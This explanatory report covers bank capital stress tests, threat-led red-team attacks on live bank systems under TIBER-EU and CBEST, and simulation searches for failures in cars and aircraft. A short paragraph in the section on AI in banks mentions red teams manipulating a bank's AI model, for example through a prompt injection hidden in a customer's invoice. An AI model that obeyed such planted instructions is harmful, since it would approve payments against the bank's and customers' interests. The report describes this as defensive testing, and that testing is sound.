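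TSB staff had used the new platform before the migration. This was a reasonable check that its functions worked, but a few thousand users put little strain on a system built for millions. TSB also chose to move most customers at once, so the first realistic test of the whole platform came after they had moved. Moving them in stages would have tested the platform under increasing load and given TSB a chance to stop after each group.

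### How a bank stress test works

In a bank stress test, nobody puts any strain on the bank itself. Supervisors apply an imaginary crisis to a model of the bank's finances, so a mistake in the model can spoil the result. (Whether attackers could break into the bank's computers is a matter for other tests.)

The crisis threatens the bank's capital, which is roughly what would be left for shareholders if the bank sold everything it owned and repaid its depositors and lenders. Losses reduce capital before they reach depositors or lenders. Regulators mostly look at common equity tier 1 (CET1), the most dependable kind of capital, as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk. A loan to a shaky company counts for more in that total than a government bond of the same size.

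The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, runs the test. It first writes a scenario with quarterly paths for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. Its models then use data from each bank to estimate how much the bank would earn and how much it would lose on its loans and investments. The Fed uses these estimates to calculate the bank's capital ratio for each of nine quarters and takes the lowest.

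Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of CET1 capital, a ratio of 12.0 per cent. By the worst quarter of the scenario, it has earned $4.5 billion and lost $7.3 billion. Before tax, and assuming its risk-weighted assets don't change, it has $9.2 billion of capital left, a ratio of 9.2 per cent.

### The stress capital buffer

Since 2020 the Fed has used this low point to set a stress capital buffer, which a bank must hold on top of the minimum ratio of 4.5 per cent:

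buffer = starting ratio − lowest ratio + planned dividends

The dividends are four quarters of planned payments to ordinary shareholders, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The formula adds them because the projection leaves them out. If the bank in the example plans dividends of 0.5 per cent, its buffer is 12.0 − 9.2 + 0.5 = 3.3 per cent. No bank's buffer can be below 2.5 per cent.

The bank's requirement is therefore 4.5 + 3.3 = 7.8 per cent, plus a surcharge if it is one of the very largest. A bank that entered the crisis with 7.8 per cent would lose 2.8 points in the scenario, pay out another 0.5 and end up at the 4.5 per cent minimum. If the bank's ratio falls below 7.8 per cent, limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses apply automatically. Its ratio is now 12.0 per cent, 4.2 points above the requirement, so it could return about $4 billion to shareholders.

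The formula was still in use in October 2026, although the buffers in force came from earlier tests. The Fed voted in February 2026 to leave those buffers unchanged until 2027. From 2028 it will average the results of the two most recent tests for banks that took part in both. If the example bank's ratio fell by 2.8 points in one test and 3.8 in the next, its buffer would rise from 3.3 to 4.3 per cent without averaging, but only to 3.8 per cent with it.

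### The latest results

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks it had tested would lose nearly $708 billion in the scenario. Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent, and every bank would stay above the minimum. The fall of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since 2020, and the falls in the previous six tests ranged from 1.8 to 2.8 points.

The banks are not necessarily safer than before, because the scenario and the list of banks change from year to year. The Fed tested only 22 banks in 2025 because some of the smaller ones take part every other year.

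| Change in the scenario | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 5.9 points, to 10% | Up 5.5 points, to 10% |
| Economic output | Down 7.8% | Down 4.6% |
| House prices | Down 33% | Down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 30% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 50% | Down 58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | Down 3.3 points, to 1.0% | Down 1.8 points, to 2.3% |

The recession in the 2026 test was milder in some ways and harsher in others. Projected loan losses rose, partly because the banks held about 10 per cent more loans. But the Fed's models project higher interest income for banks that have recently earned more of it, and 2025 was a good year. A bank can therefore do better in the test because it has just had a profitable year, even if those profits would not last in a recession.

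The results did not change any bank's buffer, but investors still watched them. Associated Press' *All 32 of the nation’s biggest banks clear the Fed’s annual* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase shortly afterwards announced a higher dividend and plans to buy back another $50 billion of its shares.

The European Union runs its test every two years. In the latest, which the European Banking Authority published in August 2025, 64 banks would lose €547 billion in a scenario of worsening geopolitical tension, and their combined CET1 ratio would fall by 3.7 percentage points to about 12 per cent. The banks make most of the projections with their own models, following common rules, and supervisors challenge the results. The test has no pass mark, but supervisors use the results when they tell each bank how much extra capital to hold. The scenarios, models and time spans differ from those in the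 American test, so the larger fall doesn't mean that European banks are weaker than American ones.

### Reverse stress tests

When every bank passes a stress test, supervisors know only that the test found no failures under one scenario. They don't know how much worse that scenario would have to be before a bank failed, or whether a quite different one would do more damage. A reverse stress test starts from a bank's failure and works back to events that could cause it. British regulators began requiring such tests after the 2008 crisis.

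The bank in the earlier example has $12.0 billion of capital and must keep at least $4.5 billion, so its testers look for scenarios in which it would lose $7.5 billion. Suppose each extra point of unemployment costs it $0.5 billion and each 1 per cent fall in property prices costs it $0.2 billion. It would lose that much if unemployment rose by 5 points and property prices fell by 25 per cent, or if unemployment rose by 9 points and property prices fell by 15 per cent. The testers pick out the most likely of the endless possible combinations and ask what the bank could do beforehand.

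In practice a bank's losses don't add up so neatly, and it is hard to think of causes that nobody has put in the model. The European Central Bank used the method for its 2026 test of geopolitical risk, asking 110 banks to find events that would cut their own CET1 ratio by at least 3 percentage points. Banks know things that a supervisor doesn't, such as which customers depend on a single shipping route. But they may also prefer to find an outlandish scenario and conclude that they are safe.

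### The record of stress tests

The Fed and the US Treasury first tested the country's biggest banks in 2009, when investors did not know which of them could survive. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury at the time. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he calls the test an ad hoc measure to reverse a loss of confidence in the banks. The supervisors published results for 19 banks and told ten to raise a total of about $75 billion. Confidence returned, but the government had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so the test was not the only cause.

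An earlier American stress test had failed badly. A 1992 law required OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to use a stress test to set the two companies' capital requirements. The companies guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. OFHEO completed the rule in 2001, after years of drafting and public comment. In July 2008 its director was still saying that both companies had adequate capital. The government took control of them in September, and the rescue cost about $190 billion.

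*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, reconstructs the part of the test that dealt with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and identifies two problems. OFHEO never re-estimated its model while the rule was in force, although mortgages and borrowers were changing, and its scenario included too small a fall in house prices. Each mistake on its own led to a serious underestimate of losses. A harsher scenario would not have been enough, because the model would still have underestimated how many borrowers default when prices fall.

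Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the EU stress test of July 2011 with a core capital ratio of 10.4 per cent in the crisis scenario, more than twice the pass mark of 5 per cent. Less than three months later, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it and break it up. Dexia had paid for long-term bonds with short-term borrowing, and as the euro crisis worsened, its lenders stopped renewing their loans. The test measured a bank's capital but not its ability to keep borrowing. It also counted market losses on government bonds only when a bank held the bonds for trading, although most banks held the bulk of theirs for other purposes.

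Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for similar reasons. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, whose market value falls when interest rates rise. The Fed had not yet tested the bank, which had only recently grown large enough and would have had its first test in 2024. An earlier test would probably not have helped. In the Fed's main scenario for 2022, short-term rates stayed close to zero, but the Fed raised them by more than four percentage points that year. In the 2023 scenario, which the Fed published a month before the failure, rates fell.

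Even a scenario with rising interest rates might not have exposed the problem. Accounting rules let a bank ignore market losses on bonds it intends to hold until they mature, so these losses would not have reduced its capital ratio. The bank realized them when it had to sell the bonds to repay depositors.

A reverse stress test would have needed only figures from the bank's annual report. At the end of 2021 the bank held about $98 billion of bonds to maturity, with a duration of 4.1 years, so a one-point rise in rates would cut their value by about 4.1 per cent, or $4 billion. The bank had $16 billion of equity, which a four-point rise would wipe out on paper. The true limit was lower because many of the bonds were backed by mortgages. Homeowners stop refinancing when rates rise, which makes these bonds last longer and lose more value. By the end of 2022 the ten-year yield had risen by about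 2.4 points and the paper loss had reached $15 billion. Over 90 per cent of deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to leave quickly once they noticed the loss, and they withdrew $42 billion in one day.

The bank ran its own tests, and some revealed problems. According to the Fed's review of the failure, which Barr led, the bank responded by changing its assumptions. When its interest-rate model showed too much risk, managers assumed deposits would stay longer. The bank also switched to less conservative assumptions after failing its internal test for deposit withdrawals.

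The Fed has since added exploratory scenarios, some with rising rates, but they don't affect capital requirements. In the 2026 scenario that would normally set the buffers, rates fall again, so some banks make gains on their bonds. This is realistic for most recessions, but it leaves out the kind of crisis that brought down Silicon Valley Bank.

### Published or secret models

For years the Fed described its models only in general terms and wrote each scenario without consulting the banks. Banking groups sued in December 2024. InsuranceNewsNet's *Proposed 2026 stress test scenarios improve transparency but leave key questions* explains that they wanted the Fed to submit its models and scenarios to public comment under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how US agencies make rules.

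The groups argue that the models work like rules. A bank whose buffer rises by one percentage point has to find billions of dollars, and if it can't see the calculation, it can't challenge a mistake or plan for next year. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the Fed is being too harsh or too lenient. FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports that six of the groups called parts of the 2026 scenario "implausible" when the Fed asked for comments. The groups have an interest in lower requirements, but their point about accountability would hold even if their complaints about severity were wrong.

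In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models in full and inviting comments every year on the scenarios and any major model changes. Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Barr (2025) opposed it in a statement with the same title, warning of an "ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort in the resilience of the system".

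One of Barr's objections is that banks will game a test they know in advance. Suppose the published model predicts losses of 8 per cent on one type of loan and 5 per cent on another, but both would actually lose 8 per cent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets could move $20 billion from the first type to the second. Its projected losses would fall by $0.6 billion and its required buffer by 0.6 percentage points, with no reduction in risk. If other banks did the same, they would all be exposed to the loans whose losses the model underestimates. Disclosure does not cause this harm where the model is right, because a bank that moves away from loans with high predicted losses then becomes safer.

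Barr also argues that public comment slows the Fed down, and the events of 2026 give him some support. The Fed kept the old buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this froze the buffers at "outdated levels" when a new test was about to provide up-to-date results.

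The OFHEO case gives some support to both sides. The regulator had published its model in great detail, and changing it meant another round of rulemaking, which is consistent with Barr's fear of a test that stops developing. But nobody forced OFHEO to leave the numbers unchanged for years, and a secret model can go out of date just as easily. Publication gave outsiders the chance to spot the problem but did not ensure that anyone would fix it in time.

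The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the changes on 30 September 2026, by a vote of 6–1 according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Besides the yearly comments and the averaging of results, the Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and use whichever causes the bigger loss, according to TNOnline's Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. This should make the test a little harder to game, since a bank that protects itself against one shock may be exposed to the other.

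The Fed expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without much effect on the total. Averaging alone could halve the swings. If each year's result is independent of the last, a two-year average typically changes half as much from year to year as a single result does. But when a bank becomes riskier, averaging also delays half of the increase in its buffer by a year. Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, said that the new test would lack credibility and could no longer assess the largest banks' capital effectively.

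*Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the banking groups later dropped their lawsuit. Barr had suggested resolving the dispute another way, by separating capital requirements from the stress test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). The Fed could then change its scenarios freely and keep them secret without altering anyone's legal obligations, and banks would gain less from gaming the models. But the Fed would need another way to set each bank's buffer, and banks could raise the same objections about secrecy if supervisors relied on their own judgement.

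## Simulated attacks on live bank systems

Large banks in the European Union have to let a red team attack their working computers, without warning the staff who defend them, to find out whether criminals could take over their payment systems. This exercise is called a threat-led penetration test because the testers copy the methods of groups that might plausibly attack that particular bank. It is separate from a capital stress test, which checks whether a bank would survive a recession.

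The method comes from the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) of the European Central Bank (ECB). TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. The ECB published the first version in 2018 for voluntary use. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the most important financial institutions to run such tests. Under the law, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, they must test at least every three years, although a supervisor can ask an institution to test more or less often. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which follow the ECB's framework so closely that banks can use the framework as a manual.

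### Choosing the bank and its critical functions

A public authority decides which institutions must take part. The European Commission's criteria cover banks that regulators consider systemically important, as well as clearing houses, securities depositories and the larger exchanges and insurers. They also cover payment companies that handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt any of these institutions whose risks don't justify a test that could disrupt live systems.

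Suppose the authority picks a large commercial bank. The test starts with a written notice to one contact person at the bank. Within three months the bank sends back a project plan and a code name. Everyone then uses the code name in place of the bank's name, because a leaked document could help real attackers. Within six months the bank must set the test's scope and get its board's approval.

The test covers the bank's critical or important functions, those whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its ability to meet the conditions of its licence. The ECB suggests including at most about ten. The bank lists the systems behind each function and gives each system at least one "flag", an objective for the red team. If the function is sending payments, one flag might be gaining the power to approve a payment. The red team can start from any of the bank's computers,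 such as a laptop in a branch office, not just the payment system.

### The control team

A small control team, mostly bank staff, manages the test from inside the bank. The only others who know about it are the board, the hired testers and intelligence analysts, and the authority. Everyone else who defends the bank's systems, including staff at its IT suppliers, belongs to the blue team. If the blue team knew about the test, they would be more alert than usual, and the bank would learn less about how they normally perform.

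This secrecy is also dangerous because blue team members who believe they have found a real break-in might disconnect the payment system or call the police. The control team therefore includes people at the top of the escalation chain for serious incidents, who can keep the response inside the bank. They can also halt the attack at any time if it might damage a system.

The control team also reduces the risk beforehand by checking that the bank can restore its systems from backups and by choosing experienced testers. The red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other members with two years each. Significant banks must hire external testers. The contract forbids acts such as deliberately interrupting a critical function, attacking systems outside the scope, and threatening or bribing employees. Real criminals don't observe these limits, so a bank that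 withstands the test may still be vulnerable to someone who bribes an administrator.

### Planning the attack

An outside intelligence company spends about four weeks studying the bank and its likely attackers. It looks for employees' passwords for sale online, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and details that staff have posted about their work. It then proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. Together, the selected scenarios must include attempts to stop a service, alter data and steal data. One scenario may use a kind of attack that the analysts expect but nobody has seen yet.

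The red team takes another two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a plan. At the example bank, the testers might play a criminal group that tricks an employee into revealing a password, moves from that person's account to an administrator's, and from there reaches the payment system. The plan also lists forbidden techniques, and both the control team and the authority have to approve it.

### Twelve weeks of attack

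The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. If one route fails, the testers may try another, as a real attacker would, and they report their progress at least once a week. If they find a critical vulnerability, the bank can fix it immediately instead of waiting until the test ends.

The testers have less time than real attackers and, like the Michigan team, cannot buy or steal inside information. The control team may therefore give them help, which the ECB calls a leg-up. Suppose the testers send convincing emails to the example bank's staff for five weeks and nobody reveals a password. The control team could then give them an ordinary employee's account, leaving seven weeks to test the defences behind the login page. Without this help, the bank would learn nothing about those defences, which it will need when an employee does reveal a password.

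If testers who were given an employee's account as a leg-up go on to reach the payment system, they have shown that an attacker with such an account could do so, but not that an outsider could. They therefore have to record every leg-up in their report. The ECB also rules out help that would defeat the purpose of the test, such as giving the testers direct access to a flag or switching off a security control.

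Sometimes the blue team catches the testers. The control team then looks for a way to continue without revealing the test. If it can't find one, the testers and the blue team may continue openly for a limited period, for example with the testers resuming each time the blue team catches them. This period counts towards the 12 weeks, so the bank doesn't have to start again.

### Replay, repair and attestation

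When the attack is over, the control team tells the blue team that it was a test. The red team has four weeks to report what it did, including the routes that failed. The blue team compares this report with its own records and writes a second one. Both teams then go through the attack together, step by step, because each has information that the other lacked during the attack. At the example bank, they might find that the monitoring software raised an alert about the stolen account on the second day, but an analyst dismissed it because similar alerts appeared every night.

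The teams also discuss or try out attacks that the testers had no time for. This joint work is called purple teaming, from the mixture of red and blue. Ideally the testers leave their tools in place until this work is finished, and then remove them. The bank has to remember that backups made during the test may contain copies of those tools.

Finally, the bank writes a summary and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible for it, when they should finish and what could happen if the bank does nothing.

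| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | About 2 to 3 weeks |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Both teams' reports, replay and purple teaming | Up to 10 weeks |
| Authority's check of the reports | Depends on the authority |
| Summary and remediation plan | Up to 8 weeks |

A bank that uses all the time allowed, but limits the simulated attack to 12 weeks, needs 62 to 65 weeks, plus the time the authority takes for its checks. Those weeks alone make up about 40 per cent of the three-year cycle, and most of the repairs come afterwards.

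The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. Authorities in other EU countries can accept this attestation instead of asking for their own test. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure. The test has no pass mark, and the ECB describes such tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". A bank can receive an attestation despite very poor defences, or be refused one after resisting every attack if someone had warned its blue team about the test.

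A good reason not to have a pass mark is that banks fearing punishment for a bad result would want easy scenarios and mediocre testers. The ECB also encourages authorities to have different people oversee a bank's test and supervise the bank.

### CBEST in the United Kingdom

The UK has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Its testers also use threat intelligence and attack live systems. British regulators strongly encourage institutions to hire a different testing company each time, because a new team brings different techniques. The regulators publish the most common weaknesses every year without naming the institutions.

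The latest findings, from the Bank of England (2025) and its fellow regulators, cover 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run financial market infrastructure. The testers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per assessment. The regulators don't give the number of failed attempts, so it is hard to tell whether this is a lot. Many of the weaknesses were basic, and most had also appeared in the Bank of England's findings for 2024.

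| Area | 2024 findings | 2025 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access | Weak passwords, passwords stored as plain text, accounts with too many rights, administrator logins that need only a password | Weak passwords, passwords stored as plain text, accounts with too many rights |
| Maintenance | Unpatched and inconsistently configured systems | The same, plus weak encryption of stored data |
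| Networks | Too few internal barriers, including between development and live systems | The same |
| Staff | Employees who fell for phishing, passwords left in shared files | The same, plus helpdesks that barely checked who was calling |
| Detection | Poorly tuned monitoring, failure to notice stolen data leaving, failure to contain testers after detecting them | Poorly tuned monitoring, failure to notice stolen data leaving |

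In 2024 the regulators wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, which implies that they had found such gaps in the 2023 round too.

Real attackers exploit some of the same weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which contributed to the 2025 findings, describes how the criminal group Scattered Spider persuaded helpdesk staff to reset passwords and the extra codes needed to log in.

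### Why the same weaknesses recur

The recurring weaknesses are clearly common in the sector, but the published findings can't show whether any one British bank failed to fix the weaknesses its earlier test found. Each year's findings cover only the institutions tested in that round, and many of those tested in 2025 were probably not in the previous one.

These tests are also poor at detecting gradual improvement. Suppose a bank has 10,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a usable password in a shared file. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99.995 per cent. If training cuts each person's risk to 1 in 10,000, the probability is still 63 per cent. A thorough red team needs only one password, so it would often report the same weakness after a tenfold improvement.

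A bank therefore has to assume that attackers will get a password, and limit what they can do with it. Requiring a second proof of identity makes a stolen password less useful, and barriers inside the network stop an intruder from moving freely. The missing barriers in the 2024 and 2025 findings are more worrying than the passwords, because an IT department can build barriers without relying on 10,000 people never to make a mistake.

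The regulators say this happens because institutions often repair a particular fault without fixing its cause. For example, a bank might delete a spreadsheet full of passwords, but its staff will make another if the approved password store is too awkward to use. The regulators recommend checking afterwards that a repair works and has reduced the bank's exposure. A second test could also compare how long the red team took to reach the same flag and how soon the blue team noticed, which would show progress that a list of weaknesses would not.

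### Testing after release

Like Netflix's experiments, these tests are realistic because they use live systems. A copy of the payment system would probably lack forgotten accounts from ten years ago or a tired analyst on the night shift. But the bank learns about the failures only after customers depend on the system, and real attackers may have found them first. The Washington, D.C., elections board could abandon online ballot return after its trial, but a bank can't easily switch off its payment system, so it has to fix the failures while the system is running.

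When simulated attacks are three years apart, a weakness that appears at a random moment between them will exist for 18 months on average before the next attack begins, unless something else reveals it sooner. Banks therefore need other tests too. DORA requires clearing houses and securities depositories to check for vulnerabilities before they deploy new software for critical functions. The TIBER-EU framework also allows a bank to include systems that are not yet in service in its test, provided that this doesn't interfere with testing the critical functions.

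### AI in banks

The 2025 CBEST findings discuss AI mostly as a help to attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI has made phishing easier and that staff may find malicious messages harder to recognize. The regulators also say the sector is increasingly exposed to attack, partly because it relies more on AI.

A threat-led test can include a bank's own AI systems, because the scope depends on what a system does rather than how it works. If payments are in scope and an AI model helps approve them, the red team could try to manipulate the model. The bank could also use its one forward-looking scenario to test an attack on the model, such as a prompt injection hidden in a customer's invoice.

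## Searching for the situations in which vehicles and aircraft fail

Car and aircraft makers have to find dangerous failures before passengers are on board. Many of these failures depend on a rare combination of events, such as another driver swerving just as the sun blinds the car's camera. Engineers therefore do much of their testing in simulators, where nobody gets hurt, and often have a program search for the combinations that end in a crash.

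### Broken parts and misjudged scenes

Car makers follow two international standards. ISO 26262, from 2011, covers the danger from electrical and electronic parts that malfunction, such as a camera with a broken cable. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers the danger that remains when every part works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation, or when people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. It applies, for example, if the camera works but the software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky.

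In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The human operator was not watching the road. No sensor or computer had broken, so tests that only simulated hardware failures would not have found the problem.

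*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the research, treats fault injection and the search for dangerous situations as separate methods with different aims, but notes that fault injection can help find dangerous situations. For example, a brake that responds slightly late may do no harm on an empty road but cause a crash in heavy traffic.

### From a false pedal signal to a safe state

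The ISO 26262 test process includes fault injection at several stages of development. Suppose an electric car has two sensors on its accelerator pedal. The controller sets the motor's power from sensor A and uses sensor B as a check. The car must never accelerate unless the driver presses the pedal, and its engineers have calculated that a false signal becomes dangerous after 300 milliseconds.

The testers connect a device between sensor A and the controller. While the pedal is at 10 per cent, the device changes A's signal to 90 per cent, and the motor's power starts to rise. The controller compares the two sensors every 10 milliseconds. One mismatch could be electrical noise, so the controller waits for five in a row, which takes up to 50 milliseconds. It then turns on a warning light and cuts the power, which falls to zero over the next 100 milliseconds. The car is now in the safe state,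 coasting while the driver can still steer and brake. It has reached this state within 150 milliseconds, half the time allowed.

If the controller waited for 25 mismatches, it would need up to 350 milliseconds and fail the test. The testers also try other faults. If sensor A sticks at 10 per cent, the controller can't detect the fault until the driver moves the pedal. If both sensors share a power supply, a drop in voltage may shift both signals equally, so comparing them won't reveal the fault. The MARS computer had a similar weakness when a fault lasted long enough to spoil both runs of a task.

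Engineers repeat such tests inside the chips, where faults can occur in far more places. According to *RESCUE* (2019), a campaign of these tests on a digital chip design typically takes hundreds of thousands of simulations. Driverless cars need a more complicated safe state, such as stopping at the roadside, because nobody is there to take over from the computer.

### Describing a scenario in numbers

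To search for dangerous traffic situations automatically, engineers need a scenario described by parameters, a simulator to run it, and a measure of how close each run came to failure.

For example, suppose a car under test is driving at 30 metres per second when another car moves into its lane ahead of it at 25 metres per second. The parameters are the two speeds and the gap between the cars. If the test car takes one second to react, it closes the gap by 5 metres. If it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it closes another 2.5 metres before it has slowed to the other car's speed. The cars therefore come within 12.5 metres of each other if the gap starts at 20 metres, and within 2.5 metres if it starts at 10. Neither run ends in a crash, but the search program can use these distances to determine that a smaller gap is more dangerous.

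Testers could try every combination of three parameters, but ten parameters with ten values each have 10 billion combinations, which would take over 300 years to test at one second per run. The program instead changes the parameters a little at a time and keeps the changes that bring the cars closer together, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code.

### Adaptive stress testing

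A search like this can nearly always find a crash, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out. An oncoming car only has to swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, and no design could avoid that. Their method, adaptive stress testing, therefore looks for the most probable failure. It tries to

maximize p(x<sub>1</sub>) × p(x<sub>2</sub>) × … × p(x<sub>T</sub>), provided that the run ends in failure

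Here x<sub>t</sub> is the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or another driver's turn, and p(x<sub>t</sub>) is its probability given the situation at that moment. The probabilities come from data or from experts.

The search program uses reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error which choices earn a high score. At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is a small penalty for a common event and a large one for a rare event. The program gets a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise loses points according to how far the run was from failure. The bonus has to be large enough to make the program look for a failure first and then for a more probable one.

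Adding the logarithms of probabilities ranks the runs in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a crash can result from three small disturbances in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or from a single violent swerve with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The first route has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a score of −6.9, while the second has a score of −11.5. The program ranks the first route higher, so engineers learn about the more likely crash.

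### Near collisions with ACAS X

The ACAS X system warns pilots about other aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or stay level, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace TCAS, which airliners already carried. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes in a simulator and counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

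The FAA supplied ACAS X as a finished program. The testers could restart it and run it forward, but they could not read its internal state or set it to a chosen point in a flight, so they had the search choose the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the search can return to any moment by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led to it. Engineers can also replay a failure to study it.

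The search ran up to 2,000 simulated flights for each of 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18 of the encounters. Given the same computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. These rates are much higher than the risk in service, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to danger and the search then chose the pilots' movements to increase that danger. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

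In one of the 18, ACAS X told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The simulated pilot took five seconds to react, and by then that aircraft was the lower one, so the pilot climbed towards the other. ACAS X reversed its advice too late.

The three-aircraft tests exposed a problem with coordination. For each pair of aircraft, ACAS X separately decides which one climbs and which one descends. If an aircraft gets conflicting messages from the other two, it normally stays level while they fly around it. In some runs, all three got conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem, which is good evidence that the search finds real weaknesses as well as quirks of the simulator.

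Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, looking for encounters in which only one failed. In 2,700 encounters they found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and a second search found 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. ACAS X gives its warnings later to avoid unnecessary ones, which sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. Earlier warnings would prevent some of these near collisions but also disturb pilots more often. On large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near collisions than TCAS, and an aviation standards body accepted it in September 2018.

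The simulated pilots always obeyed TCAS after a fixed delay, so the search could not find accidents like the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. In that accident, which killed 71 people, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb.

### Estimating a crash rate from staged danger

Adaptive stress testing provides examples of failures, but it doesn't show how often the system fails. Engineers could simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes, but these are so rare that most of the computing time would go on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so:

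P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ c<sub>i</sub> × p(x<sub>i</sub>)/q(x<sub>i</sub>)

The sum covers n runs. For run i, c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise, p(x<sub>i</sub>) is the probability of the run's events in ordinary traffic, and q(x<sub>i</sub>) is their probability in the test.

Suppose a car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and half of these cases end in a crash. The true rate is then 5 crashes per million trips. If testers instead have a car cut in on one trip in ten, 1,000 runs produce about 50 crashes. Cut-ins are 10,000 times more common in the test than in ordinary traffic, so each crash is counted as 1/10,000 of a crash. The estimated rate is 50 × (1/10,000)/1,000, which is also 5 per million. The method works only if every kind of crash that can happen in ordinary traffic can also happen in the test.

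The hard part is deciding which dangerous events to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, March 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to do this. The surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. At first the network had trouble learning because most traffic is uneventful, so the team removed the moments with no danger from its training data. In one experiment, these moments made up 99.3 per cent of the total.

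In the basic simulation, a car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway and crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs. Measuring that rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or about 190 million runs. With the trained traffic, the car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 runs, and an average of 91,000 runs gave the same precision, which was about 2,100 times faster. This estimate needed roughly 290 crashes instead of 30 because some crashes counted for much more than others.

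The team also put a real car with open-source driving software on two test tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual cars. They reached the same precision after about 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Ordinary virtual traffic would have required over 20 million tests on each, so the method was more than 100,000 times faster. For 25-kilometre trips in simulation, it was only about 940 times faster. These figures compare numbers of tests and leave out the work of training the network. The method is still useful to developers who want to test every new version of their software, since doing so on public roads would take hundreds of millions of miles.

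### Between the simulator and the road

Running more simulations, or choosing them better, reduces the error due to chance but not the errors in the simulator. A simulated car might brake at 8 metres per second squared when the real one manages only 5 on a wet road. From 20 metres per second, the simulated car would stop in 25 metres and the real one in 40. A faster method would then give a very precise estimate of the simulated car's crash rate, which would still differ from the real car's.

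Feng and colleagues varied only the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road. They suggest adding factors such as weather, but this would require large amounts of data on how often each condition occurs. Their track tests used a car with real brakes and steering, but the other cars were virtual, so they couldn't spray water on a lens or reflect a radar beam.

An automated search may also exploit mistakes in the simulator. If a bug occasionally makes a pedestrian appear from nowhere, the search will learn to trigger it because that is an easy way to cause a crash. Engineers therefore have to examine the failures and repeat the important ones on a track where possible. They can also recreate real drives in the simulator to see whether the simulated car behaves like the real one.

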